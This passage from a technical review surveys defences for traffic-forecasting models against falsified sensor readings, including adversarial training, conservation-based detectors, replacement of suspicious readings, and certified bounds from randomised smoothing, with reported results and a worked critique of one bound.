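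In the table, the undefended model's forecast fell by 37 mph when the attacker lowered the readings by 10 mph. A slowdown to 58.6 mph can be the start of a jam, so a somewhat lower forecast is reasonable, but such a mild slowdown would not usually justify a forecast of 31 mph. Most of the error therefore comes from the model's exaggerated response to the false readings. A model can learn to respond less strongly without ignoring real congestion, which is another reason to think that a defense against plausible false readings may be possible.

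Zhang says that even after training the model on false jams, an attack still increases the forecast travel time by 26%, enough to make drivers change route. On a five-mile trip that is 70 seconds, which would matter only if another route were almost as fast. Without that training, the attack adds more than five minutes.

### Detectors based on conservation

VetTraffic learns what normal differences between sensors look like. A physical law could be harder for an attacker to get around. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, used the fact that people don't appear or disappear at a street junction. At every junction $n$,

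$$\text{people arriving} - \text{people leaving} = s_n,$$

where $s_n$ covers those who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. Their model estimates the flow on 9,842 street segments in Melbourne from 58 pedestrian counters. It raises an alarm when the counts differ too much from its predictions, or when its estimated flows break the rule.

The alarm threshold is based on scores from a period without attacks. A threshold higher than 99% of those scores should give false alarms about 1% of the time, as long as conditions stay the same. The system keeps adjusting the threshold as conditions change.

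Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker with full knowledge of the system could do without setting off the detector. With one counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4% of the city's pedestrian traffic if the detector didn't use the conservation rule and 4.3% if it did, a reduction of 54%. With 20 counters, a third of the total, the attacker could misplace 62.8% without the rule, and the rule reduced this by only 19%. The rule helps less in this case because an attacker who controls many counters can invent a flow of people that nearly obeys it.

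The rule has to follow the real street network. With five counters under attack, it reduced the damage by 39% when streets were linked by their actual connections, but by only 9% when Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues linked them by distance. They explain that the rule then only requires nearby flows to be similar, which an attacker can easily arrange. VetTraffic's comparisons between neighbouring speeds are closer to this weaker check.

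Detection was slow, with a median delay of 64 hours for an optimised attack on five counters. Attacks that increased the false counts gradually over 30 days took a median of 79 hours to detect, and 26% of them went unnoticed for a week. Five-minute road data might allow faster detection than these hourly counts, but a traffic forecast is out of date within an hour.

Unusual conditions also caused false alarms. When the researchers replayed data from the pandemic, the system raised alarms in 42% of hours in the first month and took 19 days to adjust. A detector on a road network could have similar trouble after a bridge closure or heavy snowfall.

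Conservation applies to vehicles as well as pedestrians, but checking it requires counts. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY contain only speeds, which are not conserved. Flow data such as PeMS-D4 could support the check if sensors also covered the ramps. Over five minutes, the check would have to allow for vehicles building up in a queue. The Melbourne model can ignore this buildup because a street segment empties well within an hour. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) describes earlier methods for roads, including one that checks speed data from vehicles for inconsistencies.

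A detector can also set the limits for adversarial training. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained a forecaster on attacks kept just below the detector's alarm threshold, instead of attacks with a fixed bound. On traffic data from San Francisco, this lowered the error under attack by 5% and raised the error on clean data by 6%.

Their results also show that a weak test can make a defence look stronger than it is. In a separate test with a simpler detector, PGD raised the undefended model's error to 0.069 on the same data. An attack that only scaled the readings up or down, by an amount chosen to avoid the alarm, raised the error to 0.261 without using the model.

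### Replacing suspicious readings

Once an operator has identified the false readings, they can replace them. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes a method that replaces a reading with a statistical prediction from earlier readings when the reading differs sharply from the sensor's own past or from its neighbours. A slowdown as gradual as the one in the freeway example might not trigger the replacement.

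Estimating failed sensors' readings from the working sensors is effective when the operator knows which ones have failed. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) compared this method with the common practice of inserting an average value. When every sensor in the test group failed, the method lowered the forecast error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04, two Californian datasets. Estimating the forecaster's internal representation of each failed sensor, instead of its readings, lowered the error by a further 13.9% and 28.6%. The forecaster needs only this representation, which is easier to predict than the full series of readings.

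A failed sensor is easy to identify because it stops reporting, but a falsified one keeps sending plausible values. Suppose B, C and D on the five-sensor road falsely report 30 mph, while A and E correctly report 60. If the detector flags all three, interpolation between A and E restores the true speed of 60. If it flags only C, interpolation between B and D gives 30 again. If a real jam produces the same readings and the detector flags all three by mistake, interpolation removes the jam from the data. Zhang rejected simple replacement because the attack may falsify the neighbours too.

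The operator could also leave out the suspicious readings. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) notes that most research on missing data focuses on filling the gaps and does not address how sensitive the forecasting models are to missing readings.

### Guaranteed limits on the damage

All the defences so far depend on tests, and a stronger attack could overturn the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given size can change the forecast by more than a stated amount. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) derived such guarantees from randomised smoothing, which averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* extended them to several related series. Let $G(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecasts are all at or below the levels $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ the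 same probability after an attacker adds $\delta$ to the readings. Then

$$\sup_r |G(r) - G_\delta(r)| \le \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_F,$$

where $d$ is the number of series, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For a city's road sensors, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. If an attacker lowers 12 readings at each of five sensors by 10 mph, $\|\delta\|_F$ is 77.5 mph. With 325 sensors and noise of 5 mph, the right side is about 279. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 279 has no effect. The noise would have to be almost 1,400 mph to bring the limit down to 1.

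The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is unnecessary. Shifting the readings by $\delta$ shifts the centre of the normal distribution that the noisy copies come from, and the overlap between the old and new distributions gives a tighter limit:

$$|G(r) - G_\delta(r)| \le 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_F}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Even with this formula, keeping the difference below 0.5 takes noise of about 57 mph, which would drown out the real traffic.

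Smoothing also gave limited protection in practice. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tested it on ten related traffic series, measuring error with a loss for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. The attacker falsified some series to spoil the forecasts for two others. When the attacker could falsify only one series, the loss was 0.153 with smoothing and 0.219 without. At the highest limit tested, it was 0.424 with smoothing, 0.464 without, and 0.197 with min-max training, the study's version of adversarial training. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these tests either, because their noise was proportional to each reading, while the proof assumes the same noise everywhere.

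A more recent guarantee covers a different threat, changes to the road graph. In *ST-GFM*, Bohra and Vijay (2026) proved limits on how much these changes can alter the output of a forecaster's graph layers, and calculated the limits for models trained on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. When they removed links at random, the first graph layer's output changed by only 2.0 to 3.1% of the limit. The proof assumes that the sensor readings stay the same, so the guarantee does not cover false readings.
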